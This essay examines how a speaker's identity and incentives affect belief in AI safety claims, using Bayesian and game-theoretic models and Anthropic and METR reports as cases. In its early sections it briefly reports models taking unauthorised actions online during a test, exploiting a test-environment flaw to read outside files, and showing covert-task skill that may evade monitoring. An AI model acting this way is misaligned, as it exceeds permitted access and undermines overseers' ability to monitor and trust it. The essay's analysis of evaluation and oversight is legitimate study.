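# How the perceived identity of the developer shapes acceptance of AI safety claims

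## Safety claims, the bodies that make them, and how people judge a source

A safety claim is a public statement about how safe or dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Companies make such claims when they release a model. Government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and academic researchers also make them, usually about models others built. Few readers can check these claims because the tests need access that outsiders rarely have and the reports can run to hundreds of pages. So people look at who is making the claim. Psychologists have studied this habit since the mid-20th century as source credibility, the degree to which listeners think a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). Credibility is harder to judge in AI because the speaker who knows most about a model is normally also the one selling it.

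Anthropic develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, the company judged that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend.

People would probably hear that sentence differently if it came from another body. A university laboratory would sound disinterested, though a reader might wonder how its staff knew enough about the model to make the claim. A government would give the sentence official weight, but a suspicious reader would ask whether ministers wanted the investment. A nonprofit focused on the dangers of AI would seem to be conceding something. The company sounds like a seller vouching for its product, but also like the only one of the four that saw the training from the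 inside. These are guesses about people's reactions, which surveys and experiments can test.

### Assurances and warnings

The sentence about Opus 5.5 is an assurance, a claim that a system is safe enough to use or release, whereas a warning is a claim that a system is dangerous. Real documents mix the two, and occasionally a single word is both.

On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. In its *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company assessed the risk as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later it kept "low" for Opus 5.5. A newcomer reads that rating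 as reassurance, while anyone who had followed the cards since June reads it as a downgrade from "very low" that the company has not reversed.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results, and it contains many of the company's assurances. In the card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic acknowledged that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. The card also includes findings that are unflattering to the company. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, and Anthropic took the model's skill at completing covert side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

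The card is based on a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed that threshold, has put safeguards in place, and judges the remaining risk low but not negligible. Readers can take that judgement as a warning about the model's capability or as an assurance about its safeguards.

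Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at once. The Opus 5.5 sentence is based on the August *Risk Report* (2026), which divides the company's case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act without their overseers noticing. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

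Outside bodies publish evaluation reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments issue official statements, including warnings. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepted that this incident and three it had reported itself reflected both a failure of operational security and alignment problems.

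### Four kinds of body, and some in between

Anthropic is one example of a company that makes safety claims about its own products. Its latest launch, on 9 November 2026, was of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises them at $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure use) and $40 per million output tokens. The section on safety and alignment, whatever its merits, is part of the same advertisement.

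Universities build some AI systems that the public uses. Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, identifies birds from photographs and recordings, and more than a million people have downloaded it. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 of its users. They trusted the app but checked its answers before accepting them, and would not have used it in some high-stakes scenarios. Misidentifying a bird, however, is far from catastrophic. On the most capable models, academic researchers mostly comment on other people's claims. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory rather than a university, did so recently in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Staff at its Centre for AI Security and Safety compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They judged how transparent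 and checkable the documents were, but did not test the models.

The UK AI Security Institute is an example of a government body that makes safety claims, and it tests models that companies have built. Governments also write the rules under which companies make their claims. Anthropic, for instance, writes compliance documents to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

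METR, the nonprofit, has come close to making the opening claim itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review concerns AI that automates research, which is related to the danger in the opening claim but not the same, though it does show a nonprofit giving an assurance and a warning in one sentence.

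Companies build the strongest models, so the other three kinds of body speak mostly as evaluators, critics or regulators. A comparison of developers is therefore partly a comparison of roles. Suppose a survey finds that people believe METR over Anthropic. METR has no shareholders, but it also did not build the model and has no release date to meet, and the survey cannot separate the two differences. A clean comparison would need a nonprofit that had trained a leading model of its own and wanted to release it. The role also affects what a speaker is likely to say, since a company that has decided to release a model has more or less committed itself to saying the model is safe, while an evaluator can conclude that it is safe or unsafe.

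These roles also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and stated that evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review of the argument behind the opening claim, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that under earlier, stricter terms Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They reported no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit, drafted a summary of its findings for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording.

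Some companies combine commercial and public purposes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its business affects. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm, which it turned into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about a quarter. A charter of this kind gives directors legal room to forgo some profit, which is a modest reason to expect more candour, but the firm still needs customers and investors. Ordinary listeners may not know about these arrangements.

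### What listeners judge when they judge a source

Separating credibility into expertise and trustworthiness is useful here because people can judge a source differently on each. Anthropic has the expertise, because its staff trained the model and can read its internal records, but people doubt its trustworthiness. With the university laboratory, they mostly doubt the expertise.

Such doubt can affect how people receive a message, whatever its content. Hovland and Weiss (1951) presented identical messages but attributed them to different sources. Readers at first discounted messages from sources they thought untrustworthy, but over time they tended to separate the content from the source. Chaiken (1980) distinguished people who work through a message's arguments from people who decide whether to accept its conclusion using an easier cue, such as the source's identity. People have reason to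 rely on such cues when judging AI safety claims. The card for the 5.1 models, for example, is more than 200 pages long, and most people have no settled opinion about misalignment to compare with what they read.

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), who studied trust in organisations, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. In their more detailed account, three perceptions contribute to trust: ability, or competence in the matter at hand; benevolence, or goodwill towards the truster apart from any profit; and integrity, or adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. For the opening claim, ability means whether Anthropic's researchers could detect a misaligned model if they had one. Benevolence means whether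 the company cares what happens to the public, and integrity means whether it follows its published policy and reports results it dislikes.

The word "trustworthiness" covers both benevolence and integrity, but a developer can have one without the other. A firm indifferent to the public might still follow its testing policy exactly, while a well-meaning firm might soften a result because it thinks the public would panic. The September change from "very low" to "low" is some evidence of integrity but little evidence of benevolence.

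Believing a claim, trusting the speaker and acting on the claim are also separate. Kim and colleagues, following Mayer's model, distinguished perceived trustworthiness, trust and behaviour. The birdwatchers they studied, for example, trusted the app but still checked it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) made two more distinctions about users and AI models that also apply to developers. Trust is warranted only if the trusted party's actual trustworthiness produced it. And distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it includes a belief that the other party may not act in one's interest. Somebody who has never heard of Anthropic and somebody who thinks it slants its reports may both decline to believe "low", and a survey could easily count them as the same.

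Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two kinds of bias that a listener may suspect in a speaker. A listener who suspects knowledge bias thinks the speaker's background keeps them from seeing the truth. Reporting bias is the suspicion that the speaker knows the truth but is under pressure not to tell it.

Both suspicions fit the opening claim. Anthropic's staff chose the tests and share assumptions about how their models work. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, they could sincerely write "low" and be wrong without knowing it. Alternatively, they might privately think the risk is moderate but write "low" because a higher rating would delay a release. Whistleblower protection helps only with the second problem, while the first calls for different tests by people with different assumptions.

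Listeners may have reasons to doubt the other bodies too. They might suspect METR's staff of knowledge bias, because people who choose a career in AI risk may be quick to see danger, or of reporting bias, because the staff could lose access after a harsh review. A government might soften a finding to protect an industry it wants to attract. A university laboratory's usual problem is lack of access, which is a shortage of expertise rather than either kind of bias.

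Harold Kelley's discounting principle, from his work around 1970 on how people explain events, is that people give each plausible cause of an event less credit when there are several. Anthropic may describe a risk as "low" because it is low, or because the company has a product to sell. A listener who has the second explanation in mind gives less credit to the first, and so learns less from the statement. (In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the statement is if true than if false.) The discount depends on perceived motive, meaning what listeners believe the speaker stands to gain from being believed. They may overestimate or underestimate that gain.

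Kelley also proposed a principle for the opposite case, in which someone acts despite a reason not to. Observers then give more weight to whatever motivated the act. By that principle, Anthropic's step down from "very low" should have earned it some belief, because it was a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if believed. But the incidents behind it were already public, one of them through a government institute, so silence would have harmed Anthropic too. People can therefore discount a developer's admissions as well as its reassurances.

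### Three views

On one view, a developer's safety assurances should persuade people less than the same assurances from a body with nothing to gain, because the developer benefits from being believed. A listener who ignores this difference is, on this view, being careless.

A rival view holds that only the evidence should count. Motives do not make a test result false, and everyone in this field has some motive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads system cards roughly this way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that misalignment risk remained low, but objected to its decision that the model did not trigger a threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the same commercial interest in both claims, so its identity alone cannot explain why he judged them differently.

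The remaining view is about how people judge safety claims, not how they should. It holds that they respond mainly to something other than the speaker's motive, perhaps to how competent or familiar the speaker seems, or to whether the claim fits what they already thought about AI. It could be true alongside either of the other views. People might give very little weight to a company's interests even if those interests deserve a lot, or they might strongly distrust a company for reasons unrelated to what it stands to gain.

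## The view that a developer's interest should lower belief in its assurances

The case for discounting developers' assurances rests on how much more likely a developer is to give them when risk is low than when it is high. If Anthropic would be almost as likely to write that its misalignment risk is low even if the risk were high, a reader learns very little from the statement, even if it is true and the people who wrote it believe it. A reader can accept this argument without thinking the company is lying.

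### What an assurance is worth

Suppose the claim is a plain yes or no. This simplifies matters, though less than it might seem. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) generally do make claims of this kind, and decision-makers still have to ask how probable it is that the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives an answer:

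P(safe given "safe") = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Before anyone has spoken, the listener believes the system is safe with probability p, the prior. The developer calls the system safe with probability a if it is safe and with probability b if it is not.

Suppose a listener's prior that a system is safe is 0.7, and the developer always gives the assurance when its system is safe, so a is 1. If the developer would also give it for one unsafe system in ten, b is 0.1 and the assurance raises belief in safety to 0.96. If it would give it for eight unsafe systems in ten, b is 0.8 and belief rises only to 0.74. If it would say "safe" whatever it found, b is 1 and belief stays at 0.7. The likelihood ratio, a/b, is 10, 1.25 and 1 in these three cases. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, Haenni and Hartmann (2005) reach the same conclusion for any number of sources, finding that reports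 have no value when they are equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A commercial interest weakens an assurance mainly by making the developer more likely to give it for an unsafe system, which raises b.

A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann shows where b might come from. Their *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a partly reliable source as one that does better than a randomiser but worse than a truth-teller. In the version that Haenni and Hartmann describe, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. For a company selling a product, it seems natural to set that probability at 1, because an unreliable seller will always say the product is safe. Then b is the listener's probability that the company is unreliable. The listener who chose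 0.1 was 90% confident that the company was reliable, and the one who chose 0.8 was 20% confident.

*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) explains that reliability in this model combines expertise and trustworthiness. An honest company can therefore still have a high b.

Doubts about the source also limit how much a listener can believe its claims. A listener with 20% confidence in the company cannot become more than 74% confident in its assurance, however many successful tests the company says it has run. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, plotted this limit for a source with a 60% chance of being reliable, and belief stopped short of certainty even when the reported evidence was "unbelievably strong". The limit applies only while listeners have to take the report on trust. If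 outsiders can rerun the tests, the company's reliability matters much less.

People do seem to combine source and evidence in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, one speaker claimed that a new drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the other speaker should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, which were especially high for fifty experiments reported in *Science*. The model predicts this, because the number of experiments can't make much difference unless the listener believes the report.

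In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink worked, before and after reading an argument for it. An argument based on endorsements persuaded them more when it came from a consumer watchdog than from a junk email. When the argument was based on test results, the source made no detectable difference. This counts slightly against the view that a bad source undermines good evidence, although with 20 students in each condition the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of motive, because a junk email looks incompetent as well as self-serving.

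Listeners can also revise their opinion of the source. Madsen and colleagues found that people thought less of a source that affirmed something unlikely, then thought better of it as other sources agreed. So a reassuring system card may lower a reader's opinion of the company if they already believe that advanced AI is dangerous and raise it if they are less worried, and both readers could be reasoning correctly.

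### Warnings and admissions

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Suppose a listener gives a 0.3 chance that a system is dangerous, and the developer of a dangerous system has a 0.6 chance of issuing a warning. If warnings scare customers away, developers will rarely issue them without cause, so the chance of a warning about a safe system might be 0.05. A warning then raises belief in danger from 0.3 to 0.84. But if warnings also attract customers, who take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", that chance might be 0.4, and the same warning raises belief only to 0.39. In 2026, critics accused AI companies of using warnings to market their systems in this way.

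An apparent statement against interest is strong evidence only if it actually harms the speaker, and how much a warning harms a developer depends on what the warning is about. A developer that says its model can break into computer networks is also advertising the model's skill, but it gets no such benefit from saying that the model sometimes deletes its users' files.

American courts have had to consider how a speaker's interest affects credibility because their rules normally exclude hearsay, statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for some statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, traced the exception to the assumption that people do not make statements that damage themselves unless the statements are true. The rule's test,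 which the Third Circuit quoted in another case, is whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if they believed it, given the risk of losing money or property or facing legal liability.

Confessions often mix damaging remarks with convenient ones. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) requires judges to decide separately whether each remark went against the speaker's interest. System cards contain a similar mix. By the court's standard, Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor deserves some belief, but it doesn't make the "low" risk rating in the same card more credible.

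Bovens and Hartmann's model gives a company more credit for an admission. If an unreliable company would never have made the admission, it is evidence that the company is reliable, which should raise belief in everything else the company says. The court's approach seems wiser when the admission is small, because a company can benefit from making a few minor ones if they make a large assurance more believable.

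An interested speaker can be unusually informative when it doesn't make the claim that would serve its interest. If a company calls 98% of its safe systems safe, and 80% of its unsafe ones, its assurance raises a listener's belief in safety from 0.7 to only 0.74, but withholding the assurance raises belief in danger from 0.3 to 0.81. Following a 1985 model by Randall Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. By the same reasoning, people who discount a developer's assurances should pay close attention when it delays a release.

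### Why cheap talk loses its meaning

So far the listener has supplied a value for b. Economists have asked what happens when speaker and listener understand each other's incentives and adjust to them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed speaker who sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk: it costs nothing to send, and the listener cannot check it.

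Suppose a company knows how dangerous its system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and always wants the public to be somewhat calmer than the truth warrants. If the public took its figures literally, the company would report 30 when the true figure was 40. The public would come to expect this and adjust upwards, and the company would lower its figures further, so precise figures could not remain credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker ends up reporting, in effect, only which band of the scale the truth lies in. The message conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge, until it becomes what *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of how AI models signal uncertainty, calls "uninformative babbling". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if the two sides have common interests, but can convey nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

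AI developers fall between these extremes. A company would suffer badly if its model caused a catastrophe, so it shares the public's interest in avoiding one, but it would probably accept more risk than the public would to release on time. If so, a coarse distinction, such as "safe to release" versus "we are not releasing this", could be believable even when a fine one is not, such as "low" versus "very low" in Anthropic's cards.

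A developer can be penalized for a false safety claim, so its assurances are not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and in between they can lie but are penalized for it. For an AI company, the penalties might include lawsuits, leaks by its own staff and loss of reputation. *The Confidence Game* cites 1985 work by Sobel in which a speaker who expects to be heard again may be more honest in order to build credibility. This is a good reason to set b below 1. But a company loses reputation only for errors that people discover, and most ratings of catastrophic risk will never be tested by events. A model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none, and a company that called the risk "very low" will seem to have been right.

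Chung and Harbaugh (2017), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a simple version of the problem with students at Indiana University. Students playing consultants knew which of two projects was better and recommended one to a student playing a client, who could accept it or choose an outside option. When consultants earned the same from either project, they made false recommendations about 10% of the time, and clients accepted roughly four recommendations in five. The experimenters then paid consultants twice as much for project A as for project B, and told the clients. Consultants recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better, and B in 13% of the cases where A was better. Clients accepted 45% of recommendations for A and 77% of those for B.

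The clients were right to discount advice they knew was biased, but they may have discounted it too much. At those rates of lying, a recommendation for A was correct about 68% of the time, and given the payoffs, a client indifferent to risk should have accepted it about that often. Dislike of risk could explain part of the gap, but clients' acceptance of recommendations for B fell only about five points short of the equivalent benchmark.

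### The objection that b is a guess

The weak point in the argument is the value of b, because nobody has watched Anthropic release a hundred models, half of them known to be dangerous, and counted how many it called safe. A critic can say that the formula only puts the listener's existing opinion of the company into mathematical form.

There is something to this, but refusing to guess b does not help. Someone who takes the assurance at face value has in effect set b close to zero, which is a strong assumption about a company with a product to sell. For a single statement, a listener who thinks b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8 should use the average, 0.45, which gives a belief of 0.84 in the assurance. The formula cannot settle an argument between two people who each feel sure of a different value. For that they need a record of past claims, such as the research on sponsorship bias in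 drug trials, and the AI field has hardly begun to build one.

Repeating an assurance does not solve the problem either. By Haenni and Hartmann's formula, ten independent sources, each with a b of 0.8, would together raise belief from 0.7 to 0.96. Ten statements from one company would not have that effect, because the same motive lies behind all of them.

The listener also has to guess how competent the speaker is, and competence can outweigh interest. Suppose a company's tests catch 95% of dangerous systems, but the company conceals half of what it finds, so it calls about 53% of dangerous systems safe. A university laboratory that reports everything but whose tests catch only 40% would call 60% of them safe. If both always recognise a safe system, the company's assurance is slightly better evidence. A listener who was initially 70% confident that a system was safe should become 82% confident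 after the company's assurance and 80% after the laboratory's. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader choosing between an aligned adviser who knows less and a better-informed one who is more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful, and replace the informed adviser only when the bias grows further. So a listener cannot decide whom to consult just by knowing that a speaker is biased.

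### Which way each body leans

A second objection is that everybody gains from being believed. Governments want authority, academics want citations and nonprofits want donations. This is true, but b rises only when a body wants to be believed about one particular answer, and the four kinds of body differ in which answer that is. The leans in the table are estimated from their incentives, and individual organisations will differ.

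| Body | Reasons to assure | Reasons to warn | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, on its own model | Sales, investment, release dates | Publicity for a powerful product; rules that burden smaller rivals | Strongly towards assurance |
| Government | Attracting investment; defending systems it has approved | Avoiding blame; winning support for new powers | Towards assurance while courting industry, towards warning after an incident |
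| University laboratory | Industry funding and access | Attention for discovering a flaw | Slightly towards warning |
| Nonprofit focused on AI risk | Keeping access to models | Donors and staff who already worry about AI | Towards warning |

Because of these leans, the same statement should carry different weight depending on which body makes it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, which goes against the usual lean of a nonprofit focused on AI risk. If such a body would call 80% of safe systems safe but only 20% of unsafe ones, its assurance would raise belief that a system is safe from 0.7 to 0.90. Its dependence on company access is a reason to lower that figure slightly. But its warnings deserve some of the discount that a company's assurances get.

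Listeners often cannot tell whether a speaker is biased, and this can distort what unbiased speakers say. In another part of their experiment, Chung and Harbaugh gave each consultant an even chance of being biased towards A or unbiased, without telling the client which. The unbiased consultants recommended B in 51% of the cases where A was better, apparently because recommending A would have made them look biased. Clients accepted 72% of the recommendations for B, although the reported rates imply that only about 65% of those recommendations were correct. An evaluator anxious to look independent of AI companies could similarly be tempted to find fault with a safe model. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019), in *Fake Experts*, identify a related problem for a listener who consults many speakers and is unsure of their motives. To limit the influence of speakers with an agenda, the listener has to give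 less weight to the honest speakers who know most.

Agreement between bodies with opposing biases is harder to explain away. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes an extreme case in which an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses earns more confidence than a more plausible one would. If a developer, a government institute and a nonprofit each reported, from separate tests, that a model had disabled the same obscure safeguard, it would be hard to believe that all three had invented it, provided they were independent. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, people lowered their opinion of agreeing sources after learning that the sources shared a background, and evaluators who rely on the same company's tests or data have more in common than that.

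## The view that the evidence should be judged and not the speaker

People who hold this view argue that a serious safety claim comes with evidence, whereas those who favor discounting treat it as something listeners must take on trust. They say that a model that passed a well-designed test still passed it, even if its developer badly wanted it to. They accept that companies have interests, but think that pointing to those interests doesn't address the claim.

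### When attacking the speaker is a fallacy

Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the circumstantial ad hominem as alleging that an opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. "Anthropic would say that, it has a model to sell" is an example. Logic textbooks usually class this move as a fallacy of relevance, because a person's motive for making a claim does not make the claim false.

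The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton was more lenient. In his book *Media Argumentation*, as Scientific American reported, he treated the ad hominem as a corruption of a good kind of argument. He thought it usually fallacious, but legitimate when the criticism of the person bears on the point at issue. One of his test questions is whether the critic wants the claim rejected outright, whatever other evidence supports it, or only wants the speaker's word to count for less. By that standard, a critic who points out that Anthropic profits from a safety assurance can reasonably ask to see the tests, but commits a fallacy by concluding from the profit that the model is dangerous.

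A speaker's interests are relevant only when the claim depends on the speaker's word. If Anthropic rates a risk "low" and asks readers to accept its judgement, its interests are relevant because that judgement is part of the evidence. Its interests don't matter when it publishes a test that anyone can rerun. Most system cards contain both kinds of evidence, so Walton's account supports the evidence-first view for only some parts of a card.

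### "Believe the Data"

A well-known defence of the view comes from medicine. In September 2012 Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published an editorial called "Believe the Data", prompted by an experiment in which doctors gave less credence to trials funded by drug companies. Drazen argued that a trial's validity should depend on its design, the quality of its data collection and analysis, and the fairness of its reporting. He also argued on moral grounds that, because patients take risks to provide the data, "we owe them the courtesy of believing the data". Howard Brody (2012) quoted and attacked this moral argument in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*.

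According to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012), Drazen also pointed out that researchers with public money have incentives of their own, including promotion and recognition. As with AI developers, the reply is that an academic, unlike a drug company, usually does not need one particular answer.

One reply was itself an ad hominem. *A Healthy Dose of Skepticism Is Well Justified* (2012), an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, accused Drazen of defending the journal's leading source of advertising revenue. That might be a reason to read his editorial carefully, but he had set out his reasoning for anyone to assess, and the advertising doesn't weaken it. The newsletter also made a stronger point, that drug companies had published trials that favoured a drug but not similar trials that showed no benefit.

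Readers cannot easily check whether a trial was reported fairly, which is one of Drazen's own criteria. Brody noted that finding what was misleading in a seven-page article could mean reading 8,500 pages of data. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), which the journal ran on its blog, listed choices that might distort a trial without making it look less rigorous. For instance, a company might compare its drug with a weaker one, or replace the main outcome with another that showed a larger effect, and the trial would still be large, randomised and blinded.

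Readers also could not assume that the journal had checked. In 2015 the COMPare project, which looked for outcomes that researchers had specified in advance but not reported, wrote to the journal about trials published there. The deputy editor, Dan Longo, replied that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, a widely used standard for reporting trials. Under the current version, set out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, authors should name their funders and describe exactly what the funders did, partly so that readers can judge the risk of selective reporting.

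Drazen later signed a proposal, discussed on a BMJ blog, to make researchers share anonymised data on each participant within six months of publication. If readers had such data, his advice would be much easier to follow.

### When identity adds nothing

The view has a precise core. Let e be all the evidence about a system and s the identity of the speaker who presents it. With p as the prior probability that the system is safe, Bayes' rule gives the odds of safety as

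[p / (1 − p)] × [P(e given safe, s) / P(e given unsafe, s)]

If the tests would give the same results whoever ran and reported them, s does not affect either probability in the second bracket and drops out. The listener then has to guess only how often an unsafe system would pass the tests, not how often the company would call one safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the same point informally in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. A character called Arthur gives a surprising claim about rocks a 90% chance of being true if it comes from a famous geologist, and 10% if it comes from a teenage delinquent. This is sensible while Arthur has only the speaker's word, but once he fully understands the arguments, he can learn very little more from the speaker's standing.

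The developer's identity may still affect p, because some developers probably build safer systems than others. But this is a judgement about the developer's engineering, and it would apply equally if someone else made the claim. The more serious difficulty is that e has to include all the evidence.

### Four passes out of how many?

Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.3 chance of passing any one safety test, independently of the others. If the developer names four tests in advance and runs only those, the model passes all four 0.8% of the time. A developer that can run twenty tests and publish any four passes will have enough passes 89% of the time, and readers will see the same four passes as in the first case.

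How much those passes should persuade a reader depends on how the developer chose them. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, an unsafe one passes with probability 0.3, and the reader starts out 70% confident that the model is safe. Four passes on tests fixed in advance raise that confidence to 99%, but four passes picked from the results of twenty tests raise it only to 72%. A reader who can't tell which happened has to estimate the chance that the developer picked the results. An estimate of 10% justifies 94% confidence that the model is safe, and an estimate of 50% justifies only 81%. So the developer's identity and motive matter again, even though every published result is genuine.

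Real tests of one model are not independent, which narrows the gap between the two procedures. In the extreme case, where a model that passes one test passes them all, an unsafe model would produce four passes 30% of the time under either procedure, and the developer would gain nothing by picking tests. Fixing the tests in advance helps only if outsiders can confirm that the developer did so, which is one purpose of public trial registers in medicine.

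AI companies have picked results in this way, though the best-documented case concerns popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had models on the same leaderboard. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check their counts, but not to dismiss them.

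Safety reports leave room for the same practice. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that developers' reports often omit basic details of method. They also warn of developers who report results only for models with safeguards already in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Under their standard, developers should state what results would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. Without that, collecting published results in one place won't solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system for collecting them that, by design, excludes commitments made before testing.

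### Reading silence as bad news

Readers could protect themselves from selective reporting by assuming that whatever a developer leaves out is bad. Two economists worked out the consequences in 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale, but he can be vague. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they should assume the box is empty. So he states the true number, even if he never expects to see the customer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product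 but not misreport them.

If the argument holds for AI, the company whose model had the safest result on a test for help with biological weapons would publish that result. The company with the next-safest result would publish too, to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on until only the worst performer was silent. Readers would then have all the evidence, provided voluntarily by companies with a stake in the conclusion.

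The speaker's identity still matters in this argument. Buyers can treat a seller's silence as bad news only because they know what the seller wants, and the buyer in Milgrom's model explicitly takes the salesman's motives into account. A buyer who refused on principle to think about motives might assume that an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples.

It also depends on conditions that AI safety claims often fail to meet. Milgrom's buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who has time for only k of the seller's N facts. The seller shows the k best, but the buyer isn't fooled, because he knows N and assumes that the hidden facts are no better than the worst one shown. A reader who sees four passed tests usually doesn't know whether the developer ran four or twenty. Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose N nobody can verify,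 but left that to others.

A silent company may also have nothing to disclose. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models firms that can delay publishing news because investors don't know whether they have any. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI model is dangerous, and a 60% chance that its developer has run a test that would show whether it is. If the developer publishes only good results, a listener who hears nothing should raise their estimate of the chance of danger to 52%, well short of certainty. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has some reason not to run the test.

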